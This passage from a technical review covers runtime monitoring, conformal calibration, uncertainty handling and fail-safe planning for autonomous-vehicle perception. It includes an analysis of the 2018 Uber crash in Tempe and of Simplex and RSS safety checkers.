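High test scores for novelty detectors can also be misleading. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a detector to tell damaged roads from clean ones, and it scored almost 1.0. However, the clean and damaged roads came from separate datasets, recorded in different countries with different cameras. Runwal and colleagues concluded that the detector had mostly learned to tell the datasets apart.

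### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a system's past errors to put a range around each new estimate, with a guarantee of how often the range contains the true value. For example, a developer may want a 90% guarantee for a system that estimates the distance to the stop line. The developer runs the system on 999 labelled images that it did not train on, sorts the errors by size, and picks the 900th smallest, say 1.5 m. When the system later estimates 40 m, it reports a range of 38.5 to 41.5 m.

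The reasoning is short. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The chance that it is among the 900 smallest is therefore 90%. In general, with n calibration images and a permitted failure rate α, the developer takes the error q at place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and gets

P(truth lies within q of the estimate) ≥ 1 − α.

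The guarantee holds for any detector, because a poor one gets wider ranges. It requires exchangeability, which means that the new case and the calibration cases could swap places without changing the probabilities. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that real data often violate this assumption.

*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to the boxes that a detector draws around objects. A box has four coordinates, so allowing a 10% failure rate for each guarantees only a 60% success rate for the whole box (100 − 4 × 10). The measured success rate was 69% to 75% on three driving datasets. The guarantee held even on a dataset unfamiliar to the detector, because the calibration images came from that dataset too.

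Calibration fails when the calibration images no longer match the road. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) calibrated the confidence threshold above which a detector reports an object, aiming for it to miss at most 20% of objects on average. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% at night. Calibrating separately for night brought misses back within 20%, but the detector then reported between 43 and 117 false objects per image. A car that switches between thresholds must also recognize the current conditions, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably identify fog.

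Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that it need not hold for each class of object. A driving system could be right 90% of the time overall but often wrong about stop signs, because they are much rarer than cars, which it nearly always gets right. Developers can calibrate each class separately if they have enough examples of each.

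Averaging over frames also hides the problem of the branch. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) avoids this by calibrating on only the worst score from each recorded run. The guarantee then covers every relevant moment of a new run, even though frames within a run resemble each other. The drawback is that a thousand frames from one drive count as a single example.

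### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these checks in one design. Several different AI perception models run at the same time, and each produces its own list of objects. A component called the Function Monitor compares the lists only for objects inside a "Safe Zone" around the car. The zone's size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance, and a majority of the models must confirm each object within it. If the models differ too much on an object's type, distance or size, the monitor raises a flag, and a voting component excludes the model that differs from the others.

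Voting doesn't help if all the models face something they never trained on. An Anomaly Monitor therefore uses autoencoders and similar networks to check the camera images for unfamiliar content. When it raises a flag, the system switches from the AI models to a fallback without machine learning. The fallback groups neighbouring lidar points into clusters and classifies them by fixed rules about size and shape, so that a box-shaped cluster counts as a vehicle and an upright cylinder as a pedestrian. With this cruder perception, the car can drive on under restrictions or carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. Either flag also starts a recording for later training, and a remote control centre can step in if the car cannot resolve the problem.

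The team tested the two monitors separately in a car park, on a Volkswagen ID.3 with one camera-based and one lidar-based model. To test the Function Monitor, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the ID.3's path. The camera model classified the box as a truck, while the lidar model found only a few points, which matched no vehicle. When the box entered the Safe Zone, the monitor flagged the conflict and the ID.3 made an emergency stop.

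To test the Anomaly Monitor, a person lay down in the road. The detector had been trained on pedestrians but not on people lying down, so the monitor flagged the scene, and the car stopped and recorded it. After the team retrained the detector with the recording, it recognized the person, and the monitor no longer flagged the scene. This shows that the detector could learn that scene, but not how well it would recognize other people in other positions.

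Aslam and colleagues describe their vehicle testing as extensive, but report only these two scenarios and give no detection or false-alarm rates. They acknowledge that they did not test the switch to the non-AI fallback, arguably the most important part of the design. The tests also used only two models, which cannot form a majority when they disagree, so the tests could not show whether the voting component would exclude the one that was wrong.

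The fallback's rules about the shape of lidar clusters may keep the car from hitting things, but they cannot identify a stop sign that requires it to stop at an empty junction. The fallback also needs a working lidar, so a failure of that sensor could disable both the fallback and the lidar-based AI model.

### Vision-language models as monitors

Comparing frames over time does not reveal that a stop sign is only a picture on a billboard, because the sign looks the same in every frame. A monitor has to interpret the scene to recognize the sign as a picture. Several teams have tried vision-language models for this.

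Runwal and colleagues showed a seven-billion-parameter NVIDIA model five frames from five seconds of video and had it answer "Normal" or "Anomaly". They cut the time per answer from about 25 seconds to half a second by compressing the model and speeding up its calculations. On clips from practice material for the British driving theory test, the model caught 77% of the hazards, but only 38% of its alarms were correct. With stronger compression, it caught 11% of the hazards, even though that compression had worked best on still images, so testing on still images alone would have missed the problem.

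The team wanted the monitor to catch at least 90% of hazards and at least 80% of its alarms to be correct. It reports meeting the second target, but that result comes from still images and used the compression that failed on video. The monitor met neither target on video.

*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, tests a different approach, in which a model predicts from the early part of a clip what a good driver would do next, then compares that prediction with what the car did. In one example, the model identified a stop sign on an overhead billboard as a picture and predicted that a good driver would drive on, so it flagged the car for braking from 45 mph to a halt. On 235 computer-generated clips, the method caught 77% of the wrong actions, compared with 54% when the model judged the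 whole clip in one step. False alarms rose from 7% to 12% of the normal clips.

In a version of the test with results broken down by error type, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are usually more dangerous. The median clip took 47 seconds to process, and the method can judge an action only after the car has taken it. For now, it is better suited to reviewing recordings than to preventing mistakes.

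Telling such a model what to look for may help. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) describes a monitor whose prompt lists types of failure found in earlier driving records. It generalized better to 200 videos from an unfamiliar crash dataset than classifiers trained on specific datasets did. A monitor that can read is presumably also vulnerable to the written commands that misled GPT-4o in Burbano and colleagues' experiments, especially if the driving system uses a similar model.

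### Why most alarms are false

A monitor can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a car misreads one stop sign in 10,000, and its monitor catches 99% of the errors and raises a false alarm at 1% of the signs that the car has read correctly. Over a million signs, the numbers are:

| | Signs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Misread | 100 | 99 |
| Read correctly | 999,900 | 9,999 |
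| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,000.

The monitors described above are much less accurate than this imaginary one. On video, Runwal and colleagues' monitor raised a false alarm in 47% of the normal cases. Its alarms were correct 38% of the time, but only because more than a quarter of the test cases contained a hazard. If one case in 10,000 contained a hazard, about one alarm in 6,000 would be correct.

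If the car made an emergency stop at every alarm from the hypothetical monitor, it would make about 100 needless stops for each useful one, and every hard stop carries some risk of being hit from behind. A single alarm should therefore usually trigger a mild, reversible response, such as easing off the accelerator and checking the map. In the earlier time-budget calculation, slowing from 30 to 20 mph doubled the time left to correct a misreading and delayed the car only slightly.

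A more drastic response is justified if the error would be bad enough. Taylor and colleagues give a simple rule for deciding whether to treat a possible object as real. If missing a real object is λ times as bad as reacting to a false one, the car should react whenever the probability that the object is real is at least

1/(1 + λ).

The same rule applies to alarms. If the probability of an error is 1%, hard braking makes sense only if an uncorrected error is at least 99 times as bad as a needless stop. That may well be true with a person lying in the road, as in the Clausthal test, but probably not at an empty junction with a clear view. The ratio is hard to calculate in practice because engineers first need to know how much harm a given perception error causes. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of the field, calls the effect of such errors on the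 safety of the whole system an unsolved problem.

More evidence can justify a stronger response. If a second monitor, equally accurate and fully independent, also raises an alarm, the probability of a real error rises from 1% to about 50%. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a developer might write responses into a system's requirements. In its example, the system estimates its confidence that the car is still within its operational design domain. If the confidence drops below 0.80, the system must alert the driver and begin a controlled deceleration within a tenth of a second. These numbers only illustrate the method, and a threshold of 0.80 means little unless the confidence score is calibrated.

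Runwal and colleagues suggest waiting for several alarms in a row before starting an emergency manoeuvre. This filters out brief glitches, but not a false alarm with a lasting cause, such as a billboard that stays in view. At half a second per check, waiting for three alarms in a row also uses up 1.5 of the 3.7 seconds that a car at 30 mph has to correct a misread stop sign.

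## Correcting a misreading in time

An alarm only shows that something may be wrong. The car still has to work out what is really there and change its plan within the few seconds that the time budget allows. A correction loop does this many times a second. For a stop sign, it works roughly as follows:

1. **Keep several hypotheses.** The car stores "a stop sign governs my lane", "the sign belongs to the other road" and "there is no sign", each with a probability.
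2. **Update them.** A sharper image, a painted stop line or a map entry raises some probabilities and lowers others.
3. **Keep the history.** When an object's label changes, its past positions and speed stay attached to it.
4. **Replan.** The car chooses a path and speed that suit the new probabilities, which may only mean easing off for now.
5. **Check the result.** If the sign should be readable from 40 m and the camera still finds nothing there, the car goes back to step 2.

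### When the map and the camera disagree

Suppose the map records a stop sign but the camera has found none. We assume for this example that 98% of recorded signs are still standing. The camera misses a standing sign on 10% of approaches, mostly because of branches and parked trucks, and correctly reports nothing at 99% of junctions without a sign. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a sign is there:

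odds after = odds before × P(nothing found, if there is a sign) / P(nothing found, if there is none)

= (0.98 / 0.02) × (0.10 / 0.99) ≈ 4.9

Odds of 4.9 to 1 equal a probability of 83%, so the car should stop even though its camera detected nothing. The calculation treats the whole approach as one observation because misses caused by the same branch are not independent.

If the city has rebuilt the junction since the survey, the car detects that the kerbs and lane lines no longer match the map. Only 30% of recorded signs survive in such places. Given the same camera report, the probability that the sign is still there is now 4%, so the car relies on the camera rather than the map.

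| Map | Camera | Probability of a sign before the camera report | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records a sign | Finds none | 98% | 83% |
| Records a sign | Finds none, with a clear view of the corner (misses 1% of signs) | 98% | 33% |
| Records a sign, but the road layout has changed | Finds none | 30% | 4% |
| Records no sign (one such junction in 1,000 has gained one) | Finds one | 0.1% | 8% |

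An out-of-date map is most dangerous in the last case, where the city has put up a new sign and the camera has detected it. The car gives the sign only an 8% probability of being real, because false detections are more common than new signs. By the rule in the previous section, the car should still stop if running the sign would be at least 11 times as bad as a needless stop. If the car also detects a painted stop line, the probability rises to 89%, assuming it detects lines as reliably as signs and the two kinds of error are independent.

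Maps also affect how a car interprets moving objects. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the maps Uber made for its test cars. Uber's staff drove each route manually while the sensors recorded its markings, kerbs, signals and signs. The automated system then compared its surroundings with the map to confirm its position. It predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow that lane, and it assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk. These assumptions are reasonable for most road users, but they were wrong for the woman killed in Tempe.

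### Evidence from other traffic and outside warnings

Other drivers' behaviour is also evidence. If several cars stop at the same line with nothing in front of them, there is probably a sign, and if crossing traffic does not slow down, it probably has priority. But drivers sometimes roll through stop signs, and a queue may have stopped for a delivery van. Three cars that cross without stopping may be following one another. An automated car can safely give such evidence more weight as a reason to slow down than as a reason to go.

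Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have applied a similar asymmetry to warnings from outside the vehicle. A roadside unit or another car can report an obstacle beyond a bend long before the automated car's own sensors detect it, but the report may be wrong. In *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System*, Hasan, Shakeri and Westphal therefore let a warning do no more than put the car into a cautious state.

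The car starts in its default state. It becomes cautious when the reported hazard is still beyond the range of its sensors but close enough that the car must start slowing down. It then brakes gently to a lower speed and avoids unnecessary lane changes. If its own sensors detect the hazard once the reported position is within range, the car enters its fallback state, which may mean a request to the driver, a minimal risk manoeuvre or an emergency manoeuvre. If they find nothing, it returns to normal driving. No outside message can trigger emergency braking or cancel a hazard that the car has detected itself.

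The distance needed to slow from speed v to the cautious speed v_c, at deceleration a, is

d = (v² − v_c²) / (2a).

Slowing from 90 to 60 km/h at 2 m/s² takes about 87 m. A car whose sensors reach 75 m would begin to slow about 162 m before the reported hazard, so that it is down to 60 km/h when the hazard comes within sensor range.

Hasan and colleagues argue that the car is never less safe than one without the warning system. A false warning delays it, and if a warning is missing, it drives as it would without the system. If the hazard is closer than reported, the car has already begun to slow. If the hazard is further away, the car detects nothing at the reported location and starts to speed up again, but it should still be going no faster than an unwarned car.

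A simulation tested the design with a motorway lane-keeping system that approached a stationary obstacle at 90 km/h. Without a warning, the car detected the obstacle 3.1 seconds before it would have collided at its current speed. An accurate warning increased this to 4.5 seconds, and one that placed the obstacle 50 m too far away increased it to 3.7 seconds. The average braking required fell from 3.3 m/s² to 1.3 m/s² with the accurate warning and 2.0 m/s² with the inaccurate one.

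The simulation had one lane and no other moving traffic, so it could not test the claim that gentle slowing creates no risk of being hit from behind. The design also assumes that messages come from trusted sources, though an attacker who forged messages could slow the car repeatedly but could not make it drive through a stop sign.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The system reported no sensor failures. It detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

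The NTSB reconstructed what the system recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
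| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | | The human operator takes the steering wheel |

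A system needs at least two positions to calculate an object's speed. Each time Uber's software changed the woman's label, it stopped using her earlier positions and treated her as a new, stationary object. When a label lasted long enough to show movement, the software assumed that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" was travelling along its lane. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s crosses a 3.6 m lane in about 2.6 seconds, so her sideways movement should have been obvious from the positions alone.

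The software also lacked the right hypothesis, because its design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. But Uber's test operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

A deliberate delay then used up most of the remaining time. The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of braking, or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this "action suppression" because it feared that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the suppression began. If it still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits after that second, it sounded an alert and slowed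 gradually. It was not designed to brake as hard as it could only to make the impact less severe.

By our calculation, the car needed about 42 m to stop within those limits, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. The delay began after that point, but it still mattered. Police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop from 43 mph in about 21 m, and the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the system recognised the emergency. Braking fully at that moment would have made the impact much slower, and might have prevented it if the brakes had responded almost immediately.

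The operator was supposed to be the safeguard, but she had looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB identified her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

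Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The engineers already knew what had gone wrong, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar case.

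### Models that revise their own plans

Several recent driving models review a planned movement before the car carries it out. *CorrectionPlanner* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner and a separately trained critic. The planner proposes the next half-second of movement, and the critic predicts whether that movement will lead to a collision within a short horizon, such as 2.5 seconds. If the critic predicts a collision, the planner adds the rejected movement to its input and proposes another.

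In simulations based on Waymo's driving data, drawing new proposals with a record of the rejected ones lowered the collision rate from 2.20% to 1.68%. Without the record, the rate fell only to 2.09%, because the new proposals tended to resemble the old.

The critic has the same trade-off as the monitors in the previous section. At its strictest setting, 87% of its warnings were correct, but it caught only 31% of collisions and gave about one second's notice. At its loosest, it caught 93% of collisions, but only 21% of its warnings were correct and the car made much less progress. The team chose a setting in between, which caught 74% of collisions and gave correct warnings 68% of the time.

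Other models review their plans with the same network that produced them. *ReflectDrive-2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner from the carmaker Li Auto that drafts a path of eight points over four seconds, then rewrites the points it is least confident about. *Intend, Reflect, Refine* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents IRR-Drive, which drafts an intention, predicts an overhead view of what would follow, and revises the draft.

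Both teams used NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short plans out of 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, comfort and progress. Other road users in NAVSIM do not react to the car. Rewriting added at most 0.3 points to ReflectDrive-2's score until the team used reinforcement learning to reward the model for the finished plan. Rewriting then added 1.9 points, bringing the score to 91.0. More than about five rounds of rewriting did not help, and too many could make a good draft worse.

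A higher total score does not necessarily mean safer driving. ReflectDrive-2 compares four camera-only planners, and its own had the highest total but the lowest scores for avoiding at-fault collisions and for keeping enough time to a possible collision. Its total was higher mainly because it made more progress.

Reviewing every plan doubled IRR-Drive's computing time and raised its score by only 0.2 points. A version that learned to review plans only in difficult scenes reviewed about a fifth of them and scored 91.3 points. *FactorDrive* (2026) describes another model that varies how much it reasons before planning. The table shows how far a car at 30 mph travels while each model computes.

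| Model | Time per plan | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| ReflectDrive-2 | 0.03 s | 0.4 m |
| IRR-Drive, no review | 1.46 s | 20 m |
| IRR-Drive, selective review | 1.70 s | 23 m |
| IRR-Drive, review every time | 3.03 s | 41 m |
| FactorDrive | 3.46 s | 46 m |

ReflectDrive-2 ran on NVIDIA's Thor, a chip for vehicles, while the others ran on data-centre processors. FactorDrive would take almost all of the 3.7 seconds available to correct a misread stop sign just to produce a single plan. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that IRR-Drive is not yet fully suitable for real-time use.

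### Can a model find its own error?

A model that reviews its own plan can improve it or make it worse. *Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained at NVIDIA that first writes a plan in words, such as "keep speed", and can then critique and correct it before computing a path. In one example, the model plans a right turn too late, then writes a critique that mentions a stop sign and crossing traffic, and corrects the turn.

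For each scene in the recorded drives, the team measured the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the six paths the model produced.

| Version | Average distance from the human path |
|---|---|
| Earlier model, without training in self-review | 0.84 m |
| New model, review switched off | 0.79 m |
| New model, reviews when it chooses (15% of plans) | 0.77 m |
| New model, forced to review every plan | 0.93 m |

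Forced review gave worse results than no review, because the "corrected" plans matched the human's manoeuvres less well than the first drafts did. About two-thirds of the new model's improvement remained when it did not review its plans, so most of the benefit came from the extra training. The model can evidently improve some bad plans, but only if it also recognises which plans to leave alone. *AutoDrive-R²* (2025) reports a "reasoning self-correction moment" in which a model resolves contradictions in its first plan, but such examples do not show how often a model misses an error or "corrects" a sound plan.

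Perception errors are harder for a model to find than planning errors. If it misses a stop sign, it reviews its plan using the same mistaken account of the scene. The system in *Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) generates an image of the next moment and checks its plan against that, but the image may lack the sign too. A separate critic may not solve the problem either. CorrectionPlanner's critic works from the tracked movements of other road users, so it would probably have approved the plan to drive on if it had received Uber's account of a stationary object outside the car's path.

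*Discrete Diffusion for Reflective Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an earlier version of ReflectDrive that fixed most unsafe plans within three rounds. The paper also includes a version whose checker had access to the true situation, which a real car would not have, and presents it only as an upper bound on performance. A model that made an error can therefore help check its own plan, but its perception should also be checked against evidence it did not produce, such as a map or a separate sensor.

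### Learning while driving

When a car corrects a misread sign, it normally changes its estimate of that junction and leaves the network that made the mistake unchanged. The commercial cars that remember signs they have passed do the same. In principle, a car could also adjust its network after each error, but the self-revising models described here learn how to correct errors before they drive.

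Peng and colleagues ran their model on recorded drives and selected scenes where a wrong choice of manoeuvre had led to a bad path. A larger model explained what was wrong, and the team used the explanations for retraining. *RefineDrive* (2026) similarly pairs failures with diagnoses and corrected paths in offline training.

*DrivingBench* (2026) tests whether general-purpose AI models driving a real Toyota Corolla can use feedback about a failure. After an attempt ended, the researchers told the model that it had probably made a mistake or hit something, asked it to reflect, and let it try again. Because the researchers pointed out the failure, this doesn't test whether the model can notice one itself.

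In traffic, a car often gets no such feedback. If it runs a stop sign at an empty junction, nothing bad happens, and a network that learned from the outcome might become more likely to do it again. Learning from a few recent cases can also damage the network's other abilities. When Peng and colleagues repeated their small sets of special examples too often in training, the model became less accurate overall, and it did even worse when they left out the large set of ordinary driving.

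Makers also have a practical reason to freeze a network after validating it, since their test results apply only to the version they tested. If every car kept learning, a fleet would soon contain thousands of slightly different networks, none of which had passed the original tests. Crashes would also be harder to investigate, because investigators would need a copy of the network's state at the moment of the crash. In Tempe, the NTSB could identify the exact software version in the car and establish that Uber's other Volvos were running the same system.

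A car with a frozen network can still record that a branch hides the sign at a particular junction and slow down there next time. To correct the network itself, the maker can retrain it on such recordings and test the new version before sending it to the fleet.

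## Planning a path that stays safe if perception is wrong

Retraining improves the next version of the software, but cars already on the road still make errors that no monitor has flagged. A planner can limit the harm by choosing paths and speeds that would still be safe if the car had misperceived part of its surroundings. Trips take longer as a result, because the car slows down for many dangers that turn out not to exist.

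### Slowing where the view is blocked

When a parked van blocks a car's camera, the perception system detects nobody behind the van, even if someone is there. A cautious planner therefore treats the hidden space as unknown rather than empty. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes this as a smaller set of safe states. Even with fully working brakes, some combinations of position and speed no longer count as safe, because someone may step out. Some planners place an imaginary "phantom" obstacle in the blind spot and drive as if it were real.

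If a person could appear at a distance s ahead, the highest speed from which the car can still stop in time is

v = b(√(ρ² + 2s/b) − ρ)

where ρ is the car's response time and b its deceleration. The table assumes a response time of half a second and hard braking at 6 m/s².

| Person appears ahead at | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 20 m | 29 mph |
| 10 m | 19 mph |
| 5 m | 12 mph |
| 3 m | 8 mph |
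| 1 m | 3.5 mph |

Applied strictly, the rule would make a car pass every row of parked vehicles at walking pace. Zheng and colleagues mention the "frozen robot problem", in which a robot that plans for the worst case finds no movement safe enough to make. They also describe a less extreme planner, which calculates everywhere a hidden road user could have reached and keeps a braking manoeuvre available, but does not assume that someone is always there. The calculation still depends on how fast the developers assume a hidden person might run.

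### Keeping a safe alternative open

In their review, Zheng and colleagues distinguish reactive planners from proactive ones. A reactive planner follows its normal plan until the car detects a problem, then switches to a fallback. This fails if the car has already entered what they call the inevitable failure set, the states from which no steering or braking can prevent the failure. A car travelling at 30 mph that first detects a stop sign 10 m before the line is already in this set, because it needs about 13 m to stop even when braking at 7 m/s².

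A proactive planner prepares for several outcomes before it knows which is true. If the car is unsure whether a stop sign governs its lane, the planner works out one path that stops at the line and another that continues. Both begin with the same stretch, called the trunk. The car drives only the first part of the trunk, then plans again with newer images. In the review's notation, any two branches b and b′ must satisfy

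u_k^b = u_k^b′ for every step k < τ(b, b′)

where u_k^b is the steering and braking at step k of branch b, and τ(b, b′) is the first step at which the car could have the information to tell the branches apart. Without this condition, the plan could have the car brake early for a sign it had not yet found.

Suppose a hedge hides the place where the sign would stand until the car is 25 m from the line. If the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 3 m/s², it can stop in that distance only from about 24 mph or less. The trunk therefore has to slow the car from 30 mph to 24 before the car can detect whether there is a sign. If there is none, the car speeds up again and has lost very little time.

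The planner can give a likely branch more weight, for example to make that path more comfortable, but every branch has to stay safe, however unlikely it is. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a car might treat a question as settled once one answer reaches a probability of, say, 95%. With that threshold, the car in the earlier map example would keep both branches open, because the probability of a sign was 83%.

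The guarantee covers only the outcomes in the tree. A planner that, like Uber's, didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk would have had no branch for the woman in Tempe. Adding every possibility soon becomes impractical, since ten independent yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 combinations.

A tree also covers only a few seconds, so the planner can require each branch to end in a state from which the car can remain safe. If the car has to abandon the trip, that state is the minimal risk condition (MRC). Zheng and colleagues define a valid fail-safe policy as one for which some finite step K exists such that

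x_k ∈ X_safe,σ for 0 ≤ k ≤ K, and

x_k ∈ X_MRC,σ for every k ≥ K.

Here x_k is the state of the car at step k, including its position and speed, and σ is the situation, such as a failed camera. X_safe,σ is the set of states that are safe in that situation, and X_MRC,σ is the subset of those states that count as a minimal risk condition. The car must reach a minimal risk condition in finite time, stay safe on the way there and remain in it. This rules out a car that hits a cyclist on its way to the hard shoulder, or one that stops on a slope and rolls back.

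The definition sets no upper limit on K and doesn't specify which stopping places belong in the set, a question covered in the next section. It also refers to the car's true state. If the car wrongly classifies the shoulder as clear, a policy can meet the definition in the planner's calculations and still cause a crash. Zheng and colleagues note that researchers rarely analyse how fail-safe manoeuvres depend on perception, or connect their definitions with those in regulations.

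### A simple checker with a veto

Nobody can currently prove that a large learned planner is safe. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha devised for control systems, avoids the need for such a proof. It pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple one that engineers can verify, and switches to the simple one when the system approaches an unsafe state.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier design that applies this idea to perception. In that design, Perception Simplex, a conventional lidar algorithm looks for obstacles and stops the car if the learned system has missed one. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

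y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. For illustration, if k is 0.01 and b is 0.3 m, the guarantee covers a 0.9 m obstacle up to 60 m away and a 0.5 m obstacle up to 20 m. With the response time and braking used in the table above, the car can then drive at up to 54 mph if it has to stop only for obstacles at least 0.9 m high, but at no more than 29 mph if it must also stop for those of 0.5 m.

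Like the lidar fallback described earlier, the checker cannot read a stop sign. It detects only that something is there, and its only response is a full stop. Because it is conservative, it can also slow the car considerably when the learned system has made no mistake.

Synergistic Simplex reduces the need for the fallback by letting the learned planner revise a rejected plan. When a planned movement fails the check, the checker tells the planner which limits it violated and requests another plan. The checker uses its own safe action only if the second plan fails too. The car therefore carries out either a plan that passed the check or the fallback, which the safety proof assumes is safe. The proof also assumes that the check never passes an unsafe action, that the car starts in a state where the fallback works, and that the checker stays within its stated operating limits. If fog takes the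 lidar outside those operating limits, the guarantee no longer applies.

Bansal and colleagues also let the checker use lane boundaries found by the learned system, which safety standards normally forbid, and derive conditions under which the guarantee still holds. They call a function "independent" if neither it nor the obstacle detector feeds into the other. A lane detector can meet that definition and still use the same camera as the obstacle detector, which leaves both open to a common-cause failure.

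### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A checker needs rules for deciding which movements to reject. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, and wanted a transparent model that could set the same minimum requirements for every self-driving car.

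The best-known rule gives the safe distance behind another vehicle. It assumes that the vehicle in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes only moderately:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Minimum safe gap | to be calculated |
| v | Speed of the car behind | 13.4 m/s (30 mph) |
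| v_f | Speed of the vehicle in front | 13.4 m/s (30 mph) |
| ρ | Response time of the car behind | 0.5 s |
| a | Its greatest acceleration during that time | 2 m/s² |
| b_min | The least it will then brake | 4 m/s² |
| b_max | The hardest the vehicle in front can brake | 8 m/s² |

The car behind travels 6.7 m at its original speed during its response time, plus another 0.25 m because it is accelerating. It then needs 25.9 m to stop from 14.4 m/s. The vehicle in front stops in 11.2 m. The safe gap is 6.7 + 0.25 + 25.9 − 11.2, or about 22 m. If the response time doubles to one second, the gap grows to 33 m. If a wet road limits the car behind to braking at 3 m/s², the gap is 30 m, assuming that the vehicle in front can still brake at 8 m/s² on better tyres.

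*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with separate decisions, to prove that cars following the rule do not collide within the model. The model leaves some things out. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the rules, describes a "no comet" assumption that excludes sudden outside events. If such an event causes a crash, or another driver causes one by recklessly cutting in, the car is not responsible under the rules. A car can therefore obey every rule and still be in a crash, which is a weaker guarantee than a passenger might expect.

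### When the formula's inputs are wrong

The main objection to RSS is that it assumes correct perception. In the example above, if the car overestimates the speed of the vehicle in front by 2 m/s, it calculates a safe gap of 18 m when it needs 22 m. If it does not detect the vehicle, it does not calculate a gap.

The car also has to estimate physical conditions. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) describes a controller that must estimate road friction before calculating how hard the vehicle in front might brake. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that the safe gap on an icy hill is very different from the gap on flat, dry pavement. A car that assumed the worst everywhere would keep such long gaps that few people would want to use it. The paper proposes dividing the operational design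 domain into small regions, each with its own limits and proof. But the car still has to recognise which region it is in, and it may fail to detect the ice.

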